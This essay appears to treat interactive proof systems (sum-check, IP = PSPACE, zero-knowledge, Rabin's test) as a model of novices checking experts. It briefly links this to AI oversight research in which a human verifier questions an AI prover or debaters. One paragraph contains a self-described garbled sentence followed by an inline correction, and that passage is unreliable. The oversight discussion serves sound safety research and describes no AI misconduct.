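# Interactive proof systems as a formal model of novices checking experts

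## The problem of checking an expert, and the terms needed

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Anyone who depends on a source that knows more than they do, such as a patient with a diagnosis or a juror listening to a forensic chemist, faces a version of this problem. Interactive proof systems, a subject in theoretical computer science, are a mathematical model of a situation much like this. A party with little computing power questions a far more powerful party that it has no reason to trust, then decides whether to believe the powerful party's claim. Computer scientists have proved how much the weak party can settle this way, and it is a great deal. It is harder to determine whether those theorems tell us anything about people who must decide which expert to believe.

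Socrates' own answer is that only a doctor can check a doctor. Critias, with whom he is arguing, has proposed that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what counts as knowledge and what does not. Socrates grants for the moment that such a science may exist and asks what good it would do someone who had it. That person could recognise that a doctor knows something. But a doctor's knowledge is about health and disease, so a proper examiner has to ask whether what the doctor says about them is true and whether the treatment is right. Nobody could pursue either question without knowing medicine, so the examiner "would have to be a doctor, in addition to his temperance". Critias accepts this conclusion.

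Socrates' argument is about reliable tests, not the haphazard ways in which people ordinarily tell doctors from quacks, as Tsouna (2022) points out in *Plato's Charmides*. The passage may also contain a joke at Critias' expense, since Critias had earlier passed Socrates off as a doctor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, credits the dialogue with the first direct statement of the problem. In his own version, a novice must choose between two experts who disagree. In this report, a novice is a person who must decide whom or what to believe in a field where they cannot assess the claims directly.

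A novice can need an expert to find an answer and still know enough to check it, as long as checking takes less knowledge than finding. Otherwise, a novice who knew enough to check the answer would have no need of the expert, and one who knew too little would seem to have no way to judge it.

### Checking and finding

Checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it. A standard sudoku is a grid of 81 cells, some with digits already printed, and the solver has to fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. If 50 cells are blank, there are 9⁵⁰ ways of filling them, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and it takes skill to rule out nearly all of these without trying them. To check a finished grid, the checker goes through 27 groups of nine cells, which takes 243 glances, and makes sure that nobody has altered the printed digits. A child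 who could not solve the puzzle in a week can do this in a few minutes, and it makes no difference who filled in the grid or whether that person is honest.

So for sudoku, Socrates' conclusion is wrong, or at least badly overstated. The checker does need to know the rules, but that is a tiny part of what the solver needs to know. Whether medicine resembles sudoku in this respect probably depends on the medical claim.

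A finished grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but an expert who claims that a puzzle has *no* solution has no grid to hand over. A complete record of every failed attempt could be far too long to read. For claims like this, the checker may do better with an interactive proof, in which the checker asks the expert questions, choosing each one after hearing the last answer, or at random so that the expert cannot prepare for it.

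### The two parties and the two guarantees

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the basic arrangement, which goes back to two 1985 papers, one by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and the other by Babai. A powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, then accepts or rejects. A *protocol* specifies who sends which kind of message and when, and how the verifier reaches a decision from the answers. When two provers argue against each other, they are usually called *debaters* and the verifier is called the *judge*.

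A protocol is useful only if it has two properties. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover who follows the protocol can get the verifier to accept it. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with a small probability, called the *soundness error*, that the protocol's designer can state in advance. A verifier could trivially achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

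The verifier has a small probability of accepting a false claim because it chooses its questions at random, and a lying prover may be lucky in the questions it gets. Repeating the protocol reduces this probability quickly. If a lying prover survives one run with probability at most one half, and the verifier repeats the run 20 times with fresh random choices and accepts only if every run succeeds, the prover's chance falls to at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

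Soundness is the more remarkable of the two because it covers *every* prover, including one who is much cleverer than the verifier and has studied the protocol for years. The verifier does not need to know the prover's character, credentials or track record, which novices in ordinary life rely on almost entirely.

### P, NP and PSPACE

To make "weak" and "powerful" precise, we can borrow a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Complexity theorists look at how the number of steps grows with the length of the question, usually written *n*. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A search through every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a machine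 doing a billion steps a second would need about forty trillion years to finish that many. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". It is rough because *n*¹⁰⁰ is also polynomial, but an algorithm that took that many steps would be too slow to use.

The verifier in an interactive proof runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. The three classes below are collections of yes-or-no problems, grouped by what it takes to answer them.

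**P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether all the towns on a map can be connected for at most a certain sum, given the price of a cable between each pair. A simple method finds the cheapest network by adding cables in order of price, starting with the cheapest, and skipping any cable between two towns that are already connected, directly or through other towns. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Khanna, Putterman and Song have found a faster method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

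**NP** contains the problems for which a "yes" answer comes with a short piece of evidence that a verifier can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial".) In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has a group of 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, the verifier only has to look up 44,850 pairs, but Fortnow says nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The general problem, in which the size of the group is part of the question, belongs to a family of tens of thousands of NP problems that are equivalent in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all.

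**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of *memory* polynomial in *n*, however long it takes. Games are natural examples. In one such game, arrows connect points on a sheet of paper, and a counter starts on one point. Two players take turns moving the counter along an arrow to a point it has not visited before, and whoever cannot move loses. The problem is to decide whether the first player has a strategy that wins against every defence. With 30 points there could be as many as 29! lines of play, around 10³¹. A machine can go through them one at a time, storing only the current line and the moves already tried at each point along it, and reusing the space for the next line. It therefore needs very little memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time.

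The game also shows why PSPACE seems to go beyond NP. Someone can prove that a group of 300 friends exists by naming its members. A written strategy would prove that the first player wins, but it has to give a good move for every possible sequence of replies, so it may be far too long to write out. No one knows of short evidence that works in general.

Each class contains the one before it. Everything in P is in NP because a verifier who can solve a problem unaided can ignore the evidence. Everything in NP is in PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can try every possible piece of evidence in turn. PSPACE matters here because it is exactly the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can decide by questioning a single prover (the theorem IP = PSPACE), and also the class that a judge can decide by listening to a debate.

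### How sure is the gap?

Nobody has proved that these classes are different. Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, since otherwise some algorithm could find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack, and does not expect to live to see a proof by human or machine. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE either, though that should be easier, because P ≠ NP would imply it.

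The autumn of 2026 moved expert opinion on P ≠ NP a little in both directions. In October OpenAI, and then Anthropic, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a central NP problem in which one must decide whether *n* true-or-false switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Under the hypothesis, the time needed must grow like 2 raised to some fixed multiple of *n*. In the new algorithm the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is still far from polynomial time, and Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman's search for a shortest tour. Then in November both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP is only one expert's estimate, but it gives a fair idea of how little has changed. It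 fell from 97% to 95% after the first result and rose to 96% after the second.

The theorems about verifiers and provers hold whether or not the classes differ, but they would be less interesting if the classes were equal. If P equalled NP, anyone could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow observes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), and a verifier would have no use for a prover who merely supplied such proofs. If P equalled PSPACE, the verifier could do everything alone. So the gap in power between verifier and prover, unlike the gap between a patient and a cardiologist, is a conjecture, though most specialists are confident that it is true.

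### Pairing the formal parts with people

The proposed correspondence runs as follows. The last column gives what each pairing takes for granted.

| Formal part | Human counterpart | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier (judge) | Novice | The novice can follow any single step, but has no time for all of them |
| Prover (debater) | Expert | Expertise works like extra computing power |
| Protocol | Rules of questioning | Both sides keep to the rules |
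| Completeness | An honest expert who is right can convince the novice | The expert can turn what they know into answers the novice can check |
| Soundness | A charlatan almost never convinces the novice of a falsehood | The novice carries out the test correctly |

Chen and colleagues propose a similar pairing for AI safety, with an AI model as the prover and a human as the verifier. They say the formal setting closely resembles the one they want.

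This is a hypothesis, and it could fail in any row of the table. Readers of the theorems should worry most about the first row, though it is the one they worry about least.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.]

The first row is the most worrying. The verifier in the theorems lacks time but never understanding, whereas a novice in cardiology may not know what many of the terms mean. A theorem cannot settle whether lack of time is a decent stand-in for ignorance. Chen and colleagues add that the classical results concern computations with an exact mathematical definition, which tasks that depend on human judgement lack.

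The theorems about debate rest on three idealizations that need the closest examination. The first is that one debater defends the truth as well as anyone could. Real debaters may differ in ability, and both may have reasons to mislead. The second is that the judge never errs on any step. Human judges do err, and they have many chances to in a long argument. The third is that every claim is definitely true or false. This holds for claims about a sudoku grid, but much less clearly for the claim that a contract is well drafted.

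## How a weak verifier can test one powerful prover

With a single prover, nobody argues the other side, so the verifier has to expose a false claim through its own questions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, took the idea of questioning the prover from the classroom. Someone writing a proof in a book has to answer every possible question in advance. A lecturer's job is much easier because they only have to answer the questions the class asks. NP covers only proofs that can be written down in a book, and they wanted a definition that also covered proofs "explained in class".

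László Babai reached a very similar definition in the same year, with a more modest aim. Certain problems about matrix groups did not seem to belong to NP, and Babai wanted to extend NP just enough to include them. According to Babai and Moran (1988), Goldwasser and colleagues were hoping for the widest class of claims that a verifier could check efficiently. In Babai's version, the verifier is the impatient King Arthur and the prover is Merlin, whose supernatural intellect Arthur recognises but whose word he does not trust.

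### The definition

Take a set *L* of strings of symbols, for instance all the sudoku puzzles, written out cell by cell, that have no solution. The claim is that a particular string *x* belongs to *L*. An interactive proof system for *L* pairs a polynomial-time verifier *V* with an honest prover *P*, whose computing power has no limit, and must meet two conditions:

- If *x* is in *L*, then *V* accepts with probability at least 2/3 when it talks to *P* (completeness).
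- If *x* is not in *L*, then *V* accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever prover takes the place of *P* (soundness).

The class IP contains every language *L* that has such a system. The verifier has to trust only its own coin flips. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that the fractions 2/3 and 1/3 are only a convention, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and take the majority verdict.

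The definition is lopsided, since it asks for proofs that *x* is in *L* and says nothing about proving that *x* is outside it.

### A blind tasting and a pair of graphs

Suppose a guest says that two colas taste different, and the host cannot tell them apart. The host turns away, tosses a coin, pours one of the two into a glass and asks the guest which it is. A guest who really can taste the difference gets it right every time. If the colas are the same, the glass contains no clue to how the coin fell, so a bluffer is right with probability 1/2. The host tosses the coin afresh for each round, so the bluffer gets through *k* rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which for ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. The host learns that there is a difference without ever tasting it. (The glasses and the temperature must not give the answer away, or the guest will have proved only that the bottles differ in some way.)

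In *Lecture Notes 21*, Bun (2023) uses a similar test with an Impossible Whopper, a plant-based burger, to introduce a protocol about graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, even though each has six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point.

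To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover just hands over the relabelling. To prove that they are *not*, the prover would seem to need to rule out all *n*! relabellings of *n* points, and in the 1980s nobody knew of any short written evidence that would do instead. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof that works like the tasting:

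1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover names the graph that the shuffled copy came from.
3. The verifier rejects if the answer is wrong.

With the hexagon and the triangles, the prover only has to see whether the copy is in one piece or two. Large graphs may require an enormous search, but the model gives the prover unlimited computing power. If the two graphs are isomorphic, however, shuffling either one produces the same range of copies with the same probabilities, so the copy carries no information about the coin flip. Any prover, however powerful, then identifies the coin flip correctly with probability 1/2, and using *k* copies reduces the soundness error to 1/2ᵏ. The verifier can send all *k* copies in one message.

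The coin is secret here, but in Babai's version of interactive proofs Merlin sees every coin that Arthur tosses. Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that the same claims have proofs in both versions, because any protocol with secret coins has a counterpart with public ones that needs at most two more messages. For graphs, Merlin proves that a set is large, using a technique that Babai and Moran describe. If the graphs have no symmetries, shuffling both of them yields 2 × *n*! different labelled graphs when they are not isomorphic, and only *n*! when they are. Arthur picks a random rule that sorts labelled graphs into 4 × *n*! bins, picks one bin and asks Merlin for a shuffled copy that falls into it, along with the shuffle that produced it. Merlin can do this at least 3/8 of the time if the graphs are not isomorphic, and at most 1/4 of the time if they are. Arthur can tell these two rates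 apart by repeating the test enough times.

### The sum-check protocol

The graph protocol is tailored to one problem. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) introduced a far more general method in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a sum with too many terms for the verifier to add up.

A small example has all the working parts. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + *x*, and let the prover claim that the values of *g* add up to 3 when *x* and *y* each run over 0 and 1. This is true, since *g* is 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), 1 at (1, 0), and 2 at (1, 1). Both parties calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so that 150 becomes 49. An honest run might go like this:

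1. The prover adds up over *y* only, leaving *x* open, and sends the result: *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = *x* + 2*x* = 3*x*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for *x*, gets 0 + 3 = 3, and sees that this matches the claim.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and sends it. If 3*x* was right, then *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) must be 30. A claim about four terms has become a claim about two.
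3. The prover sends *g*(10, *y*) = 10*y* + 10. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for *y* and gets 10 + 20 = 30, as required.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, for which the prover's last expression gives 80. Nothing remains to be summed, so the verifier works out *g*(10, 7) = 70 + 10 = 80 alone, and accepts.

Now suppose that a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 4. If it sent the true expression, 3*x*, the verifier would catch the lie immediately, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. So the prover sends 4*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The verifier picks 10. The prover must now defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) is 40, when it is really 30, so it sends another false expression, 20*y* + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 30. The verifier picks 7, where this expression equals 150, or 49 modulo 101. But *g*(10, 7) is 80, so the verifier rejects.

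The liar could have escaped if the verifier had picked 0 instead of 10. The expressions 3*x* and 4*x* agree at *x* = 0, so the false claim would have become a true one, and the liar could have answered honestly from then on. But 3*x* and 4*x* are straight lines, and two different straight lines cross at most once, even modulo a prime number such as 101. The liar can choose where the false line crosses the true one, but has to send the line before hearing the verifier's number. The liar therefore escapes with probability at most 1/101 in each of the two rounds, and at most 2/101, or just under 2%, over the whole run.

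The verifier must also reject anything that is not a straight line, because a curve of high degree could cross the true line at many of the 101 points. It knows the true polynomial is a line because neither *x* nor *y* is raised above the first power in *g*. In general, two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. With *n* variables and a prime *p*, a lying prover escapes detection with probability at most *nd*/*p*, which the verifier can make as small as it likes by choosing a large enough prime. In *PHYS771 Lecture 16*, Aaronson compares the prover to the girl in Rumpelstiltskin, trapped in bigger and bigger lies until the verifier can catch one.

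### Turning a logical formula into a polynomial

A translation from logic into algebra, called *arithmetization*, connects sums like this to claims an expert would want to prove. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which equals *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The statement that exactly one of two switches is on, "*x* or *y*, and not both", becomes the polynomial *h*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *xy*). This polynomial is 1 for the two settings that make the statement true and 0 for the other two, so adding it up over all four settings counts the ways of making the statement true. At *x* = 10 and *y* = 7 the logical statement means nothing, but the polynomial still has a value, 21 modulo 101. The sum-check protocol relies on these extra values because two different polynomials of low degree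 disagree almost everywhere, whereas on the original settings a lie could affect just one term out of billions.

An expert who says that a sudoku has no solution can therefore prove it. One standard translation uses 729 switches, one for each digit in each cell, and turns the rules and the printed digits into a list of conditions on these switches. The expert claims that the polynomial for the whole list adds up to 0, and the sum-check protocol tests this claim in 729 rounds.

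The prime has to be larger than any possible count, since modulo 101 the verifier could not distinguish 3 from 104. For a formula with 100 switches and 400 conditions on three switches each, a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰ is big enough. The degree is at most 1,200, so the soundness error is at most 100 × 1,200 / 2¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10²⁵. The verifier needs 100 rounds instead of about 10³⁰ additions.

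This surprised theorists, who, according to Lund and colleagues, had generally believed IP to be not much larger than NP and had expected claims of the form "there is no solution" to lie outside it. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes how quickly that view was overturned. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced by e-mail a proof system with several provers for the *permanent*, a sum of *n*! products taken from an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers. Counting the solutions of a logical formula reduces to computing a permanent. By 11 December a group in Chicago had a version with a single prover, which it announced two days later. Researchers then raced to find out how far the method could go, until Adi Shamir, writing from Israel, settled the question on 26 December with a message headed "IP=PSPACE".

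### From counting to PSPACE

Shamir's theorem extends the method from counting solutions to deciding who wins a game. Claims about games alternate between "there is" and "for every", as in "there is a move for me such that, for every reply, there is a further move for me", and so on. When the players move by setting switches, deciding whether such a claim is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

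We translate these statements by replacing "there is" with a sum and "for every" with a product, each over 0 and 1. The result is zero if the statement is false and positive if it is true. In one game, an opponent sets switch *x*, then I set switch *y*, and I win if exactly one is on. I can always win, and the translation gives a product over *x* of sums over *y*, (0 + 1) × (1 + 0) = 1. If I have to move first, the translation gives a sum over *y* of products over *x*, (0 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 0, so I have no winning move.

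The prover and verifier can work through the sums and products one variable at a time, much as before. But each product multiplies two polynomials and can double the degree in the remaining variables, so after 100 products the prover might have to send a polynomial with around 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. This obstacle had stopped the Chicago group. Shamir got round it by repeatedly replacing old variables in the statement with fresh copies, so that no variable passes through more than two products. Alexander Shen later found a simpler remedy. The sums and products use only the values at 0 and 1, where *x*² = *x*, so the parties can keep replacing *x*² with *x*, with the verifier making an extra check each time that the prover has done this correctly.

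The theorem also states that IP contains nothing beyond PSPACE, which is easier to prove. Given any protocol, a machine with polynomial memory can explore the possible conversations one at a time. By averaging over the verifier's coin tosses and taking the maximum over the prover's possible messages, it finds the best chance any prover has of persuading the verifier. The theorem also removes an asymmetry in the definition of IP, which requires proofs only for true claims. A machine that can decide a question with polynomial memory can just as easily give the opposite answer, so for every claim in PSPACE, either the claim or its denial has an interactive proof, whichever is true.

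Aaronson illustrates this with an alien who knows everything about chess. If the alien beats us, we learn only that it is the better player. But it could prove to us which side has a winning strategy, or that neither does, by translating chess (with a reasonable limit on the number of moves) into sums and products.

### Why the questions must be random

If the dishonest prover in the example had known in advance that the verifier would pick 10, it could have claimed a sum of 4 and sent 88*x* + 59. Modulo 101, the values of this line at 0 and 1 are 59 and 46, which add up to 4, and its value at 10 is 30, the true value. The prover could then have answered truthfully for the rest of the run, and the verifier would have accepted a false claim. The prover could cheat in the same way if the verifier announced 10 and 7 together at the start, so the verifier must reveal each number only after the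 prover has committed to an answer.

If the verifier tosses no coins, the claim and the prover's earlier answers determine each of its questions, so the prover can work out the whole conversation alone and write it down. Anyone can check this transcript in polynomial time by confirming that the verifier would ask those questions and accept at the end. NP is defined by short proofs that can be checked in this way, so without randomness, a conversation lets an expert prove only what they could have proved in writing.

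The small risk of accepting a false claim is also unavoidable. Goldreich and colleagues cite a proof that systems with no soundness error can handle only problems in NP. In such a system, no sequence of coin tosses and answers could lead the verifier to accept a false claim, so a written record of one successful conversation, including the coin tosses, would be conclusive evidence. The risk of rejecting a true claim can be eliminated, since any interactive proof can be redesigned so that an honest prover with a true claim always succeeds.

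### Provers with limited time

An honest prover in Shamir's theorem may have to do an impossible amount of work. Even in the sum-check protocol with 100 variables, it must add up 2¹⁰⁰ terms, which no human or machine could manage. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum therefore looked for *doubly-efficient* interactive proofs, in which the prover is efficient as well as the verifier (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*). The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier runs in much less time than it would need to do the computation itself.

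For example, a sum over 20 variables has about a million terms. If each variable occurs only to the first power, the prover evaluates the polynomial about two million times over the whole protocol, only twice as often as it would to compute the sum. The verifier conducts 20 short rounds and evaluates the polynomial once. However, proofs of this sort cover only claims in P, which the verifier could settle alone if it had enough time.

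The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum applies the sum-check to many kinds of computation. It arranges a computation in layers of simple steps, each layer using the results of the one before. The prover starts with a claim about the final output, and a sum-check reduces it to a claim about the previous layer. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a claim about only the input, which the verifier can read for itself. The verifier's work grows mainly with the number of layers, so the protocol saves a lot of work when many steps can run in parallel, but little when each step has to wait for the previous one.

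The time limit applies to the honest prover. Under what Chen and colleagues call *statistical* soundness, a cheating prover may still have unlimited power. Some protocols have only the weaker *computational* soundness, which protects against cheating provers that run in polynomial time.

### What the verifier has to be given

Until the last step of a sum-check, the verifier only checks the prover's messages against each other, so a prover who lies consistently can pass every check up to that point. The verifier catches the lie by computing one value alone, *g*(10, 7) in the example, which requires the formula for *g*. Similarly, the verifier in the graph protocol needs the whole graph in order to shuffle it.

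A table of the values of *g* at 0 and 1 would be a poor substitute for the formula. With 100 variables the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and changing any one of them would change the polynomial's value at almost every other point, so reading a sample would not help. The verifier therefore needs a complete and explicit description of the claim that is short enough to read. Beyond that, it needs little more than the ability to do arithmetic and toss coins. But if some step of the expert's reasoning depends on a person's judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear, there is no formula for that judgement that the verifier could evaluate at values other than 0 and 1, such as 10.

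## What a novice knows after a successful check

Suppose the guest in the cola tasting names the right drink twenty times in a row. Under the rules of the tasting, the host accepts the claim that the colas differ, and has excellent grounds for believing it. But the host still doesn't know what the difference is, and a friend who hears about the tasting the next day has only the host's word for it. A student who works through a short textbook proof can usually accept the theorem, justify believing it, understand why it is true and convince a classmate. An interactive proof can leave a novice able to do only the first two.

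### From soundness error to credence

Acceptance is only the output of the protocol, and a machine with no beliefs can produce it. How strongly the novice should then believe the claim (their *credence*) depends partly on how plausible it was beforehand. The soundness error limits the probability that a false claim will pass, but the novice wants to know the probability that a claim which has passed is false.

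Suppose that 1% of 10,000 claims are true, that true claims always pass the check, and that false claims pass as often as a soundness error of 1/3 allows. Then 100 true claims and about 3,300 false ones pass, so a claim that has passed is true with probability 100/3,400, or about 3%. Even a novice who has done the check correctly should still consider the claim very likely false. If the soundness error is instead 1 in 2²⁰, fewer than 0.01 false claims pass on average, and the novice's credence in a claim that has passed rises to about 99.99%.

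Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, derives a general bound for tests that true claims always pass:

P(false, given that it passed) ≤ soundness error × P(false) / P(true)

How confident a novice should be after a successful check depends partly on the novice's credence in the claim beforehand. Each extra round multiplies the soundness error, the chance that a false claim passes, by a fixed fraction, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given confidence grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the claim. If a liar survives each round half the time, a novice who starts at 99 to 1 against the claim has less than one chance in 10,000 of being wrong to accept it after 20 successful rounds. A novice who starts at a million to one against needs 34 rounds to reach the same confidence.

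These figures assume that the novice carries out the test correctly. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw that lets any false claim through, such as a coin whose tosses the prover can predict, a novice who starts with 1% confidence in the claim should end up at about 91%. More tosses of the same coin will not help.

*A logic of interactive proofs* (Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer, 2021) formally describes what the novice gains. In its logic, a run of the protocol can give the verifier a justification for believing that the prover knows the claim. This happens with probability close to 1 if the prover has the evidence, and close to 0 otherwise. The axioms also allow justifications only for true claims. So a verifier fooled by a dishonest prover who gets lucky is convinced but not justified, even though the conversation may look exactly like an honest one. Most people would probably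 call this verifier justified but unlucky. That usage seems better for novices, who have to decide what to believe without knowing whether they were fooled.

### Knowing that a claim is true without knowing why

A novice who has checked an expert's claim through 729 rounds of the sum-check protocol has overwhelming reason to believe that a sudoku has no solution, but may not know which printed digits make it unsolvable. According to a standard quoted by Fortune (2026), someone who understands a result could regenerate it from the idea behind it. The novice has a list of polynomials and random numbers, which doesn't help them regenerate the result in this way.

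The novice learned something from the check, even though the rules and the printed digits already imply that there is no solution. Many formal theories of knowledge describe an ideal reasoner who knows every consequence of what they know. Scott Aaronson's 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that such theories leave out the work needed to reach those consequences. The largest known prime at the time was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Anyone could in principle find the next prime by testing one number after another, yet nobody would say that they knew it. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for writing out the first number but not the second.

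This seems right about why a novice needs the expert, but it is less precise than it looks. "Polynomial time" describes how a method's running time grows as questions get longer, so strictly speaking it does not apply to a single number. It also concerns what a person can work out, which is different from understanding why the answer is true.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

An expert may even want the novice to learn nothing except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called a protocol that achieves this *zero-knowledge*. Take two large isomorphic graphs, and a prover who knows the relabelling that matches them but wants to keep it secret, perhaps because it serves as a password. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave a protocol for this:

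1. The prover shuffles the labels of the first graph at random and sends the result.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two original graphs, and asks how to relabel that graph to get the shuffled copy.
3. The prover answers, and the verifier checks the relabelling.

A prover who knows an isomorphism between the two graphs can show how a shuffled copy matches whichever graph the verifier picks at random. If the graphs are not isomorphic, no copy matches both, so a lying prover fails each round with probability at least one half. Each answer on its own is a random shuffle, so it doesn't help the verifier find the isomorphism.

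The verifier could have forged a record of the conversation without the prover by tossing the coin *first* and then shuffling the corresponding graph. When the graphs are isomorphic, these forged records have exactly the same probabilities as real ones. A protocol is defined as zero-knowledge if, for every true claim and whatever the verifier does, the verifier could have produced such a record alone in polynomial time. The verifier therefore can't work out anything from the real conversation that it couldn't have worked out from a forged one.

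The same trick lets a forger write down 20 flawless rounds "proving" the false claim that a hexagon and a pair of triangles are isomorphic. So the record should not convince anyone who was absent. The verifier has better evidence because they know that the coin flip came after the copy arrived, which the record cannot establish.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended zero-knowledge proofs to every claim in NP, assuming that secure encryption is possible. An expert can therefore prove that a sudoku has a solution without revealing any digit of the solution.

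Records of other interactive proofs can be just as worthless to outsiders. Anyone who knows the random numbers in advance can write a sum-check transcript that supports a false total. The verifier is much like an eyewitness. In *A Logic of Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Knowledge Transfer)*, Kramer (2018) points out that a person may know something from observing it but be unable to prove it to an absent colleague or judge. The absent colleague can question the prover again, or the prover could publish 20 shuffled graphs and let a public lottery draw choose the questions, which would convince everyone who trusts the draw.

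### The dispute over probabilistic proofs

Mathematicians face a version of this problem even when there is no prover. To find out whether a large number *n* is prime, they can use Michael Rabin's test, which picks numbers below *n* at random and checks whether any is a "witness", a number with a property that shows *n* is not prime. If *n* is composite, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses, so the chance that ten random picks include none is at most 1/4¹⁰, or less than one in a million. Mathematicians rely on such tests in cryptography, but they do not count them as proofs.

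The philosopher Don Fallis has argued since 1997 that they have no good epistemic reason for this, though they may have reasons of other kinds, such as taste. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A good epistemic reason would have to be some aim of inquiry that accepted deductive proofs serve and probabilistic proofs do not.
2. Avoiding error is not such an aim, because some probabilistic proofs are more reliable than some deductive proofs that mathematicians accept.
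3. Being able to correct errors later is not such an aim either.
4. Nobody has proposed another aim that explains the practice.

Rabin's test is more reliable than trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root of *n*, because it gives several chances to catch a composite number. Fallis's reason is that Rabin's test is shorter and so leaves less room for mistakes, since trial division can take nearly 10²⁰ divisions for a 40-digit number. But if *n* is the product of two different primes, only one of those divisions can reveal it, so trial division wrongly passes *n* only if the slip happens there. Suppose that each check that should reveal *n* as composite has one chance in a thousand of failing through a slip, independently of the others. Trial division then passes the product of two primes one time in a thousand, and Rabin's test with ten random picks does so at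 most about one time in a million. Mathematicians now have a deductive test that runs in polynomial time and may be more reliable than either, but Fallis replies that they still accept trial division as a proof.

Fallis recalls that mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Kempe's "proof" that four colours suffice for any map. In another case, two groups of topologists produced proofs of contradictory results, and nobody could find an error in either proof. By contrast, someone who doubts the result of a Rabin test can check it by picking more numbers.

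Easwaran answers that Fallis has missed another aim, transferability. A proof is *transferable* if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each of its steps. Suppose a journal prints ten numbers and states that none is a witness that *n* is composite. A reader can confirm this, but a composite *n* also has some non-witnesses, and the author could have searched for ten of them. To be convinced, the reader has to believe that the author picked the numbers at random, and nothing on the page shows that. The forged graph record has the same defect.

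Easwaran has found a real difference, but it may not justify the practice. A sceptical reader can rerun Rabin's test with new random numbers, probably in less time than it takes to read an ordinary proof.

An interactive proof is harder to check again because the prover has to be available for another round of questions. Easwaran describes transferability as a social virtue that a solitary mathematician would not need, and leaves open whether it is important enough to keep shaping mathematical practice. By the same reasoning, a juror who has to persuade eleven others needs transferability, but a patient deciding whether to have an operation does not.

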